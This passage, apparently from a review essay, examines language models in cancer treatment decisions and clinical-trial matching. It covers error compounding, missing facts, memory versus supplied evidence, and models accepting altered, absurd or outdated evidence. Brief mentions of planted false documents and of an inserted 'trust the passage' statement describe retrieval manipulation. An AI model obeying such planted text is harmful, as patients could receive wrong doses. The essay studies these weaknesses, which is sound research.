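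A median survival of 14 months on drug C corresponds to about 60 deaths per 100 patient-years, and a hazard ratio of 0.70 lowers that to about 42 on drug A. If weak kidneys add 10 deaths per 100 patient-years on either drug, the rates become 70 and 52, so drug A still prevents 18 deaths and the hazard ratio is 0.74. If drug A also causes 18 deaths per 100 patient-years in patients with weak kidneys, both rates are 70 and the benefit is gone. Trial T cannot distinguish these possibilities because it excluded such patients. The exclusion makes its estimate less certain for Mrs. N., but it is not evidence that the drug fails.

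The exclusion is not a reason to choose drug C either. Trial T kept patients with weak kidneys out of both groups, so a model that switched her to drug C would be choosing another drug that the trial had not tested in patients like her. Direct evidence of harm would count against drug A. The safety notice is such evidence, but it calls for a lower dose rather than a different drug.

Investigators exclude some patients for their safety and others because a second illness or drug would make the result harder to interpret. Some exclusions have little justification, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, and many seem to make little difference to the measured effect. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes Trial Pathfinder, a program that recreated completed lung cancer trials from the records of tens of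 thousands of patients and recalculated the hazard ratio under different combinations of criteria. Relaxing the criteria more than doubled the number of eligible patients and changed the hazard ratio by only 0.05 on average. This offers Mrs. N. only limited reassurance, because a small group can do badly even when the average barely changes, and a limit on kidney function probably matters more than most when the kidneys clear the drug.

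Eligibility limits also change. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) collects 11,913 revisions of eligibility criteria from the protocol amendments of 5,735 trials. If an amendment had lowered trial T's limit from 50 to 40, Mrs. N. could have joined with no change in her kidneys or tumor. Software that matches patients to trials therefore needs the current version of the criteria. To judge whether a trial's results apply to a patient like her, a doctor would also want to know how many patients with weak kidneys enrolled, which the criteria do not show.

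### From thousands of trials to one decision

Suppose the oncologist also asks which open trials Mrs. N. could join. Matching software usually filters the available trials, finds the relevant facts in her record, judges whether she meets each criterion, and combines the judgments.

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, the best-known early system, which is built on GPT-4. To filter trials, GPT-4 writes keywords from a summary of the patient. The system runs a keyword search and a vector search for each one, then merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion. On average, the first 500 results contained 86.2% of the relevant trials, so about 14% were excluded before the model checked any eligibility criteria. When the researchers searched with the summary itself, the first 500 results contained 50.0% of the relevant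 trials.

Similarity search does not suit some requirements, because the descriptions of an open trial and a closed one can be almost identical, and so can their vectors. In *End-To-End Clinical Trial Matching with Large Language Models*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2024) therefore applied exact filters first, for fields such as country and recruitment status, then ran a vector search on the remaining trials. From 105,600 cancer trials, their system found the ones experts had preselected in 93.3% of test cases.

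Jin and colleagues tested synthetic patients, 183 in all, with summaries that averaged between 89 and 156 words, so the facts were easy to find. A real cancer record can run to dozens of pages, with the mutation in one report and the end date of a treatment in another. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes* (Shetye, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract published by the company Tempus, compared two ways of searching such notes. One system retrieved a fixed set of passages by similarity. In the other, the model ran up to eight searches, reviewing the results and rewording its query each time. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro and could review up to 64 passages per question.

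Shetye and colleagues found that repeated searching raised accuracy on 618 eligibility questions from two lung cancer studies, from 68% to 80% for one study and from 77% to 84% for the other. It made little difference on 148 simpler questions about a single genetic change, where both systems were 95% to 96% accurate. Both conditions used the same model, unlike in Lee and colleagues' test of "deep research" systems, and the same passage limit, so the gain very likely came from the search. Shetye and colleagues measured only whether the answers matched expert labels, not time or enrollment.

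Next, the model judges each criterion. For an invented open trial, U, the result might look like this:

| Criterion of trial U | Mrs. N.'s record | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: mutation M | Genetic report confirms it | Met |
| Inclusion: growth during treatment with drug B | Scan shows growth | Met |
| Exclusion: filtration rate below 30 | 40 | Not met |
| Exclusion: active hepatitis B | No test on file | Unknown |
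| Exclusion: pregnancy | Age 71 | Not applicable |

An exclusion criterion labelled "not met" does not rule the patient out, but the label is easy to confuse with "not applicable" and "unknown". *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes an older adult for whom the reference label on a reproductive exclusion was "not applicable", while all four versions tested answered "not met". Neither label excludes the patient, although the scoring counts "not met" as an error in this case. Confusing "unknown" with "not met" is more serious, because it treats a missing hepatitis test as a negative result.

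The last step is to combine the judgments. Mrs. N. meets both of trial U's inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria that her record covers, so she may be eligible and needs a hepatitis test. TrialGPT instead turns the judgments into scores, such as the percentage of inclusion criteria met, and uses them to rank trials. A ranking helps in deciding which trials to look at first, but no single percentage can establish eligibility. For example, Mrs. N. meets 100% of trial T's inclusion criteria but could not join it.

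### How errors build up

Three physicians checked GPT-4's judgments on 1,015 pairs of patient and criterion and agreed on the right answers. GPT-4 was correct 87.3% of the time. The individual physicians, measured against the same agreed answers, were correct 88.7% to 90.0% of the time. Those pairs came from 105 combinations of patient and trial, or just under ten criteria each. If every judgment has the same chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of judging ten criteria all correctly is

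0.873¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

GPT-4 would complete about a quarter of such trials without an error, and the physicians only 30% to 35%. A system would need to be right on 99% of individual criteria to complete 90% of them without an error.

Independence means that an error on one criterion does not change the chance of an error on the next. In practice, errors probably cluster. A model that misreads when drug B ended may misjudge every criterion that depends on that date, but make no mistakes on another patient whose record is clear. Clustering raises the share of error-free trials, which would reach 87.3% in the extreme case where a model gets either all ten criteria right or all ten wrong. Criteria also differ in difficulty. GPT-4 was right on 89.9% of inclusion criteria and 85.9% of exclusion criteria.

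Not every error changes the final decision, but strict matching with an imperfect model turns away many eligible patients and admits few ineligible ones. Suppose each error reverses the judgment on one criterion. A patient who meets all ten criteria is accepted only if the model makes no errors, which happens 26% of the time. A patient who fails one criterion is accepted only if the model misjudges that one and gets the other nine right, which happens about 4% of the time. A clinician who checks only the accepted patients will never see the wrongful rejections, which are the more common error.

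More accurate judgments on individual criteria quickly reduce errors in the overall decision about a patient's eligibility. RECTIFIER, a system from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, answers eligibility questions using passages it retrieves from a patient's notes. Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026), in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, report that it was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria for a heart failure trial. For the overall decision, its sensitivity (the share of eligible patients it accepted) was 92.3% and its specificity (the share of ineligible patients it rejected) was 93.9%. Staff who reviewed the same kind of record had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 83.6%.

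### Facts that the record does not contain

A better search or a stronger model can find a fact that is hard to locate in the record, but not one that nobody wrote down. Doctors rarely list every disease a patient does not have, so matching software needs a rule for diseases the record doesn't mention. Ferber and colleagues told GPT-4o to assume that an unmentioned illness was absent, but to answer "unknown" if the trial required proof or the patient's symptoms made the illness plausible. Under this rule, the model's answer about Mrs. N.'s hepatitis status depends on the wording of trial U's criterion.

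Such a rule affects many criteria at once, which is another reason errors are not independent. It also affects the answer key. GPT-4o initially agreed with the experts on 1,398 of 1,589 criteria, or 88.0%. When the experts reviewed the disagreements, they judged 39.3% to be ambiguous or to involve a human mistake, which raised the model's accuracy to 92.7%. This kind of review can only raise the model's score, because nobody rechecks the cases where the model and the experts agreed but were both wrong. Still, it shows that a good part of the measured error can come from the reference answers.

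Most of the outright mistakes in TrialGPT's explanations also involved the label "not enough information". Of the 26 explanations that the physicians marked as incorrect, eight used that label when the answer could be inferred from the record, and seven confused it with "not applicable". Only four were due to a lack of medical knowledge.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system in which a language model reads the text and a solver makes the decision. The model translates the criteria and the patient's record into logical statements and marks each fact as observed in the record, filled in by a stated rule, or unresolved. The solver is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If the patient could be eligible, it lists the unresolved facts that would have to turn out favorably. It also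 calculates the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For Mrs. N., the output would be "eligible, assuming no hepatitis B" for trial U and "ineligible unless the filtration rate rises to 50" for trial T.

On 363 patient-trial pairs from a public test set, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini was 83.8% accurate. Its F1 was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system that used a language model alone. The team traced all 59 of its disagreements with the reference answers:

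| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT and the reference treated a missing fact differently | 31 |
| The reference judged relevance more loosely than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The model mistranslated the text | 10 |
| The criterion could not be decided from a patient's chart | 3 |
| The trial description was incomplete | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements concerned missing facts, and the test set had no stated rule for handling them. Many of these cases may not be real errors, since a cautious hospital and an optimistic one could answer differently and each be consistent.

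A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of each of two other matchers on 16 cases, without knowing which system had written which. The clinician found VERDICT's explanations more useful than the first matcher's in 13 cases and equally useful in three. Compared with the second matcher's, the clinician found them more useful in 11 cases, equally useful in two and less useful in three. This small audit measured how useful the explanations were to one reader, and the patients in both test sets were synthetic.

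The researchers separately tested whether a matcher's stated reason for rejecting a patient was the real obstacle. They edited the record to remove the stated obstacle and ran the matcher again. Systems that used only a language model changed their decision to "eligible" in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, but faulty edits cannot explain the lowest rates. VERDICT's decision is mathematically guaranteed to change every time. The guarantee covers only the logical statements, so it does not help if the model has mistranslated the record.

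Another approach is to resolve missing or uncertain facts during screening instead of setting the case aside for later manual review. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system designed to do this, which Kern has so far tested only on synthetic cases.

### Real patients and real records

A 12-month study by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues tested a trial-eligibility system on 3,804 real patients with advanced cancer. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) describes the study, and Massive Bio (2026) announced it as a study of its own platform. Language models extract facts from the patients' records, which totaled 157,367 pages, or about 41 per patient. The system then checks those facts against a structured map of cancer concepts and applies the eligibility rules by fixed logic. Two oncologists supplied the correct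 labels.

The system's F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt and 0.67 for GPT-4 when told to reason step by step. CancerNetwork credits the fixed logic and standardized concepts for most of the gain, but the study's tests make this doubtful, because the score fell only to 0.79 without the concept map and to 0.78 without the division of work among several models. Much of the gap to GPT-4 probably came from other differences, such as tuning for cancer records.

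The F1 is also hard to interpret. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 patient-trial pairs that the system screened, or 75%. If 75% of pairs are true matches, a program that accepted every pair would have an F1 of 0.86. However, the system's reported F1, sensitivity and specificity (the last two both about 84%) together imply that fewer than half of the scored pairs were true matches, so the F1 was apparently calculated on a set with a different share of matches.

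Problems with dates caused 32% of the errors, and missing structured data caused 28%. The software sensibly flags incomplete data instead of guessing, but this disadvantages patients whose records are scattered among several hospitals. The score was about 7 points lower for Black patients than for white patients, which the researchers attributed mainly to gaps in documentation.

Screening time fell from about 120 minutes per patient to 30, including the clinician's check. Keeping the concept map current took about 20 hours of a curator's time and four of an oncologist's each month. The study measured correct labels and time saved, but not whether more patients joined a trial.

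In an earlier, small user study at the National Cancer Institute, TrialGPT had cut the time experts needed to judge cases by 42.6%. One expert judged each case with the system's help and another without it. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody had shown such gains in routine work. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, brought the system closer to routine work by adapting it to hospital notes and running it on a small model, Mistral 7B, inside their own institution. They screened 149 patients for one trial on psychosis in Alzheimer's disease.

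The system was right about 144 of them, or 97%, but only 11 patients were eligible, so a program that rejected everyone would have been right about 138. Sensitivity is more informative. The system found nine of the 11 eligible patients, while a study coordinator who reviewed 55 of the most likely candidates found four. With so few eligible patients, the system's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. Its three false matches were two patients with Lewy body disease, a different form of dementia, and one with a recent heart problem that the protocol listed as a safety exclusion.

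### The randomized comparison in heart failure

RECTIFIER has the strongest evidence because researchers at Mass General Brigham tested it in a randomized trial, assigning 4,476 patients to either manual or RECTIFIER screening for a heart failure study. In the RECTIFIER group, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients the software had marked as eligible. The staff who then called eligible patients did not know which method had selected them. The figures below come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

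| Outcome | RECTIFIER and staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was the time until staff established that a patient was eligible. At any given time, patients in the RECTIFIER group were found eligible at 1.78 times the rate of those in the manual group, and their enrollment rate was 1.79 times as high. Patients found eligible were about equally likely to enroll in either group (last row), so the additional enrollment came almost entirely from finding more eligible patients.

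Random assignment should have put nearly the same number of eligible patients in each group. But the difference does not show that RECTIFIER judged individual charts better than the staff did, because screening ran for a set period and the staff may not have reached many of the charts. The reason for the difference hardly matters to a trial that is short of participants, since patients cannot enroll if nobody opens their charts.

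The enrollment result is based on only 54 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and three of the researchers reported recently acquiring equity in a company, AIwithCare. The result is still much better evidence of practical value than agreement with labels. But the study compared software plus staff with staff alone, so it cannot show what the retrieved passages contributed.

Parikh and colleagues have since run a randomized comparison of screening for cancer trials, which Oncology News covered in *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening*. They used old records, so they could compare accuracy and speed but not enrollment.

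### Adding eligibility criteria to a dossier

All of these experiments concern recruitment. For a treatment decision like Mrs. N.'s, the useful test would give a model an evidence dossier first and the trial's eligibility criteria second, and record what changed at each step. No published experiment appears to have done this, so it is unknown whether adding the criteria changes the treatment a model recommends, makes the recommendation more accurate, or only changes the reasons given for it.

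The nearest equivalent is a stepwise test in the VERDICT study, and it covers only matching. The researchers gave two matchers, each run on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, progressively more help with missing facts, and measured how often the final decision was the one that written rules required.

| Information supplied | Matcher 1, GPT-5-mini | Matcher 1, GPT-5 | Matcher 2, GPT-5-mini | Matcher 2, GPT-5 |
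|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and criteria | 67.5% | 70.2% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| Rules added | 64.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Structured facts added | 68.9% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| Rules already applied to each missing fact | 71.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 81.1% |

Supplying the rules made little difference, and one matcher's decisions agreed with them slightly less often than they had by chance without them. Structured facts helped a little. Even when the researchers had already applied the rules to every missing fact and the model only had to combine the results, 19% to 29% of the decisions were still wrong by those rules. A model may therefore draw the wrong conclusion even from a dossier that states trial T's exclusion correctly.

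An experiment on applicability could use the same stepwise design. A model would recommend a treatment for Mrs. N. from the case alone, then with a dossier that omits trial T's exclusions, and then with the exclusions added. If the dossier includes the safety notice, the right answer at the second step is already drug A at 100 milligrams. Adding the exclusions should lower the stated certainty without changing the drug or dose. A switch to drug C would mean the model had treated a lack of evidence as evidence of harm.

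The test would also need patients for whom the right response is different. Some would belong to a group that the trial's investigators excluded because an earlier study had found the drug dangerous for them, and the model should change its recommendation. Others would fail only a practical criterion, such as distance from the hospital, and the model should change neither its recommendation nor its stated certainty. Without both kinds of patient, a model could pass by sounding a little less certain in response to every exclusion.

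## Whether the model uses the supplied evidence or what it remembers

Suppose a model receives the dossier on trial T and recommends drug A for Mrs. N. The recommendation may come from the dossier, or from what the model learned about trial T in training. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the difference appears if a curator later corrects the dossier and the model, still relying on its training, gives the same advice.

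Comparing a model's answers with and without the dossier only partly shows whether it used the supplied evidence. If the model was wrong without the dossier and right with it, the dossier probably made the difference. If it was right both times, the comparison doesn't show whether the dossier contributed. This will often happen with well-known trials, because they were probably in the model's training data.

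### Two ways to tell text from memory

Researchers use two tests to determine whether a model is using the supplied text or its memory. In content removal, they cut the text back step by step and measure accuracy at each step. If a model can still give a trial's result from the title alone, it must be using something other than the reported data, such as a hint in the title or a memory of the trial. In the other test, which uses counterfactual evidence, they deliberately alter the text. If they reverse a trial's result, the text and the model's memory lead to different answers, so the model's answer shows which it used.

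A little arithmetic shows why reversal is the sharper test. Imagine a model that remembers the right result for 80% of trials and the wrong one for the rest. It follows the text in a share f of cases, always reading it correctly, and otherwise answers from memory. With true abstracts, its accuracy is

f + 0.8(1 − f),

which is 80% if it never uses the text and 100% if it always does. With reversed results, scored against the reversed text, its accuracy is

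f + 0.2(1 − f),

which is 20% if it never uses the text and 100% if it always does. The gap between the two kinds of model grows from 20 points to 80.

ClashEval, from 2024, is an early medical example. According to *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026), ClashEval used drug information pages from UpToDate in which GPT-4o had changed the doses.

### 250 cancer trials with the evidence removed or reversed

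Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, ran both tests on 250 randomized cancer trials. Seven major journals had published the trials between 2005 and 2023, so the models' training data probably included many of them. For each trial, the models had to output one word indicating whether it had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome its investigators had chosen in advance. Of the 250 trials, 146 (58.4%) had met it.

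The researchers supplied the title and abstract, then the title alone, then only the article's digital object identifier (DOI). To reverse the trial's result, they edited the sentences about the primary endpoint and left nearly everything else unchanged, so a model could still recognize the trial from its drugs, patients and design. In a last condition, they added the trial's real DOI to the altered abstract to strengthen the conflict between the abstract and what the model remembered. The table gives accuracy. In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the altered result.

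| Supplied text | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and altered abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Title, altered abstract and real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models scored 79% to 88% from the titles alone, so the 96% to 97% in the top row is weak evidence that they relied on the supplied text. Only 13 of the 250 titles had to be edited when the results were reversed, so few titles can have stated the result. Someone who used those 13 and guessed "positive" for all the others would score about 61%. The models did better than that, so they must have used subtler hints in the titles, information about the trials learned in training, or both.

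The DOI-only scores are weaker evidence of memory. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 69%, so they may have done no better than a program that always answered "positive". GPT-5.2 did better, but a DOI can indicate the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish more successful trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials to separate such patterns from memory of a particular trial.

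The models nearly always gave the altered result when shown an altered abstract. If memory caused every remaining error, and title-only accuracy measures how well each model remembers the trials, then about 1% of GPT-5.2's answers came from memory, 2% of Gemini's and 5% of Claude's. Adding the real DOI did not change GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered the accuracy of the other two by about a point each. Most of Gemini's and Claude's errors were on failed trials that the altered abstracts reported as successes. On those 104 trials, the DOI added about four errors for Gemini and two for Claude.

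Windisch and colleagues did this for all 250 trials and did not single out famous ones, so their average could hide a stronger effect of memory on the few trials that textbooks and reviews discuss constantly. The task also made it easy for the model to use the supplied text, because each prompt held a single abstract that explicitly stated the outcome. In a treatment decision, the model is more likely to draw on memory because it has to combine the abstract with other knowledge.

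### Evidence that no clinician would accept

A reversed result is still believable, because trials often fail. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested evidence that should have raised suspicion. They started from 203 questions that Cochrane reviews had answered, each paired with the reports of the relevant randomized trials. A typical question asked whether, given these studies, an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment relative to its comparator. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word such as "blirbex" or with the name of an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as heroin.

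Nine models answered, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they could always choose "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose it more often for the swapped treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, the swap made little difference, and the models mostly gave the answer that fitted the original treatment. A prompt that urged skepticism helped a little, but each model's average rise in "uncertain" answers after the swap was still below 13 percentage points.

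The models' written reasoning rarely included an objection. One response contained doubts about an article that included cocaine in an HIV treatment. Another contained a suggestion that "SIM card" might mean some flat, absorbable material. When the reports concerned toxic substances, up to 80% of the outputs contained no sign of doubt. Larger models did no better than small ones, and a model with extra medical training did no better either.

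In a case study of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from objects using the model's internal activations. They then applied it to the word "toaster" in a set of altered trial reports. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled "toaster" a treatment. Inserting the word into random sentences from trials did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one model, but it is consistent with the pattern in the answers, where knowledge available at the start had no influence by the end.

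The result is alarming, though less so because of how the questions were worded. The phrase "Given these studies" makes the question about what the studies found, so "higher" can be a correct reading of a report about heroin. The models should still have included a warning with that answer. For the made-up words, following the reports was arguably right, since the name of a new drug would look much like "blirbex" to a model that had not seen it in training.

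### Following the text or questioning it

The study raises a dilemma, because a model that faithfully follows its context will also follow context that is false or harmful. Mrs. N.'s oncologist would want different behavior in different cases:

| Supplied text | What the model learned in training | What the oncologist would want |
|---|---|---|
| Safety notice, 2026: halve the dose of drug A | The usual dose is 200 milligrams | The lower dose |
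| Report of a trial of an unfamiliar new drug | Nothing | The trial's result and its limits |
| Hospital protocol with a misprint: 2,000 milligrams of drug A | The usual dose is 200 milligrams | A warning about the misprint |

The safety notice and the misprint both contradict what the model learned. A model that always follows the supplied text will apply the notice correctly but also repeat the misprint's tenfold overdose. Relying on memory instead would avoid that overdose, but the model would then ignore the notice and recommend twice the dose Mrs. N. should have.

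There is a good case for the model following the supplied text, because developers add context to correct what the model remembers. A hospital can inspect its documents but not the model's parameters, so if the model reliably follows the documents, the hospital knows where to look for errors. Implausibility is also a poor guide to falsehood in medicine. Arsenic is a poison, yet arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one form of leukemia, and a model that dismissed every trial of a toxic substance would dismiss the trials of that treatment.

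However, a search program usually chooses the passages, and the clinician may never read them. A junior doctor who found a protocol for 2,000 milligrams would phone the pharmacy before prescribing that dose. People can also plant false documents where a search will find them, and a model that accepts whatever it receives offers no protection against them.

Mo and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested barely distinguished between evidence they should accept and evidence they should reject, though the researchers do not claim to know how a model should respond in every case. They tried two remedies on two small models. In one, another model flagged suspicious evidence. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then received its own answer alongside the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.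 The researchers conclude that a solution probably requires changes in training.

A model could also report the conflict instead of silently choosing a side. In Mrs. N.'s case, it would give the oncologist the lower dose and mention that the guideline recommends twice as much. In the other case, it would point out that the protocol's dose is ten times the usual one. This seems best in both cases, but a model that looks for conflicts will sometimes report ones that don't exist.

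Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, measured this drawback on 2,250 general-knowledge questions, each with a true passage and an altered one. In their method, the model writes down the answer the passage implies and its own answer. If they differ, it identifies the disputed premise and chooses between the two answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised accuracy on altered passages from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on true passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than 54% of the passages are false. It could still be worthwhile with fewer false passages if following one does much more harm than rejecting a true one, as with a tenfold overdose.

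Simply telling the model to override the passage where it conflicted with established facts achieved much of the same gain, with a score of 73.5% on altered passages. Newer models followed altered passages less often even without the method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.4% on them with ordinary retrieval and 82.0% with the method. However, Gemini had generated the alterations, which may have made them harder for Gemini than for other models.

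A model's written comparison of the two answers may not show how it chose between them. To test this, Chen and colleagues inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so the written text strongly affected its answer. The accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed, so their written comparison may not have determined the answer, and a clinician could not rely on it to learn which source the model had used.

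### Documents that the model leaves out

A model can also receive a document and use none of it. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews uploaded two files to ChatGPT for each of six procedures, such as chemotherapy and liver biopsy. One was a Harvard Health article for patients, and the other was a scientific paper with further data on risks. The researchers listed 50 items that were in the papers but not in the patient articles: 30 figures, 13 side effects and seven research findings.

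The standard prompt asked for an explanation of the procedure's risks that an average patient could easily understand. None of the 50 items appeared in the results. A second prompt named both files, asked for a rewrite of the patient article, and allowed useful details from the paper if they added clarity or important risk information. With this prompt, 47 of the 50 items (94%) appeared. The team repeated the experiment on GPT-5 with nearly the same result.

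The contrast does not show that the model had failed to read the paper. When Ahamed and colleagues uploaded the paper alone, ChatGPT still left out every figure, replacing "fatigue (90%)" with phrases such as "may feel very tired". The request for simple language probably explains much of the loss, but it explains the missing side effects less well, since "dry mouth" is easy to understand. The second prompt also changed several things at once, and the team ran each condition only once per model. The practical lesson is still sound and easy to apply. A clinician who wants the model to use a particular paper should name it and state what to take from it.

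Instructing a small model to use the supplied evidence may not be enough. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its collection held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, yet adding the retrieved passages did not improve the answers. The developers suspect that their small model makes poor use of good passages, but they don't rule out that the passages add little on these questions.

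### Related text that distracts

Models sometimes use supplied text that they should ignore. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant context easily distracts language models, and in 2024 Liu and colleagues found that models often underuse details buried in long inputs. In medicine, the distracting text is usually about the right disease but the wrong patient. Kim and colleagues found that statements citing irrelevant passages were less often factual, which is consistent with distraction, but a cleaner test gives the model the right document and varies the amount of other text supplied with it.

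Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) did this with seven recent Gemini models in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. A program turned articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into 3,200 patient cases. The models wrote a management plan for each case, and a second program, calibrated against physicians' ratings, checked whether the plan followed the article. The table shows the share of plans that followed the article for the weakest and strongest models.

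| Supplied text | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Up to five articles that the model chose by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| The right article in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The relevant section of it, condensed | 86.1% | 96.2% |

The full article contained the correct advice, but it also covered other groups of patients, other degrees of severity and later lines of treatment. Replacing it with the condensed section cut the stronger model's failures from 7.6% to 3.8%. Some of that improvement may have occurred because the condensed sections came from the same extraction that produced the cases and so matched the scoring closely. Still, the ranking was the same for all seven models, and the weakest gained little from articles it had to choose and read in full. For Mrs. N., this favors a short dossier over the whole of guideline G, provided the dossier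 keeps the sentence about her kidneys.

### Outdated sources

The same team also tested what happens when the supplied guidance is out of date. They wrote 630 cases about recommendations that BMJ Best Practice had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Without added text, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average and often gave the old advice instead. A web search raised the average by 4.6 percentage points, and the revised article raised it by 15.0. Every model scored much lower with the superseded article than with no article.

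An outdated source can therefore be worse than none, because the model may have learned the newer recommendation in training, and the old text overrides it. Passage 1 in Mrs. N.'s prompt, the 2023 guideline, poses this danger. The models' plans also became much worse when Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the wrong country's edition, either the United States edition for a patient elsewhere or another country's edition for a patient in the United States.

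These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a summary of a keynote talk, reports that context influences models' answers least on facts that change over time. The Gemini models did change their answers on this kind of fact, perhaps because a long, authoritative article has more influence than a short statement, or because newer models follow their context more closely. But even with the revised article in the prompt, about 14% of their plans did not follow the new advice. The published averages do not show how often this happened because the model used the old recommendation from its training and how often because it missed the new advice in a long text.

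### Sources that disagree

A search can return the old and the new recommendation together. HealthContradict tests this situation with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers. The models had instructions to answer from the documents. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the scientific evidence. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training.

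| Supplied documents | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Correct one | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect one | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 79.8% |

With only the incorrect document, GPT-4o still gave the true answer 64.5% of the time, whereas the models that Windisch and colleagues tested almost never departed from the text. How often models follow their context evidently varies, and the documents probably explain much of the difference between these results. The cancer abstracts stated their results in a sentence or two, while those given to GPT-4o averaged more than 2,300 words and could leave their position unclear. The correct answer was also "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model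 inclined to answer "no" would appear to resist false documents.

When both documents were present, GPT-4o was 13 points more accurate if the correct one came first. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction for GPT-4.1-mini and almost none for Meditron3-8B. An ordinary retrieval system orders passages by how well they match the question, not by whether they are correct.

Disagreement within the research literature may harm a model's answers less than it first appears. In *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025), five small or older models answered questions about medicines from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The paper reports that answers shared 18.2% fewer words with the official patient leaflets when the abstracts contradicted each other, but the figures in its table give a drop of about 12%. Most of that drop also occurred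 with the abstracts that contradicted each other least, presumably because those, too, matched the question less closely than the usual search results. The contradictions account for a further loss of only about 4%. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure, since changing one number in a dose barely affects it.

Clinicians sometimes need to know that guidelines disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which authoritative guidelines contradict each other. An ordinary system returns the best-matching passage without showing that another guideline disagrees, whereas ARCagent checks for such conflicts as part of its search. It scored 95.3% on its developers' test, 6 points more than a version that retrieved first.

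### Retracted articles

Journals retract articles whose findings turn out to be unreliable. Old copies of an abstract don't show a later retraction, so a model given only such a copy needs another source for that information. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. For 82% to 88% of these articles, the models answered that there had been no retraction. When given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound articles, they wrongly identified only 28 as retracted. The models seem to treat articles as valid by default, which is usually correct but makes them nearly useless for identifying retracted ones.

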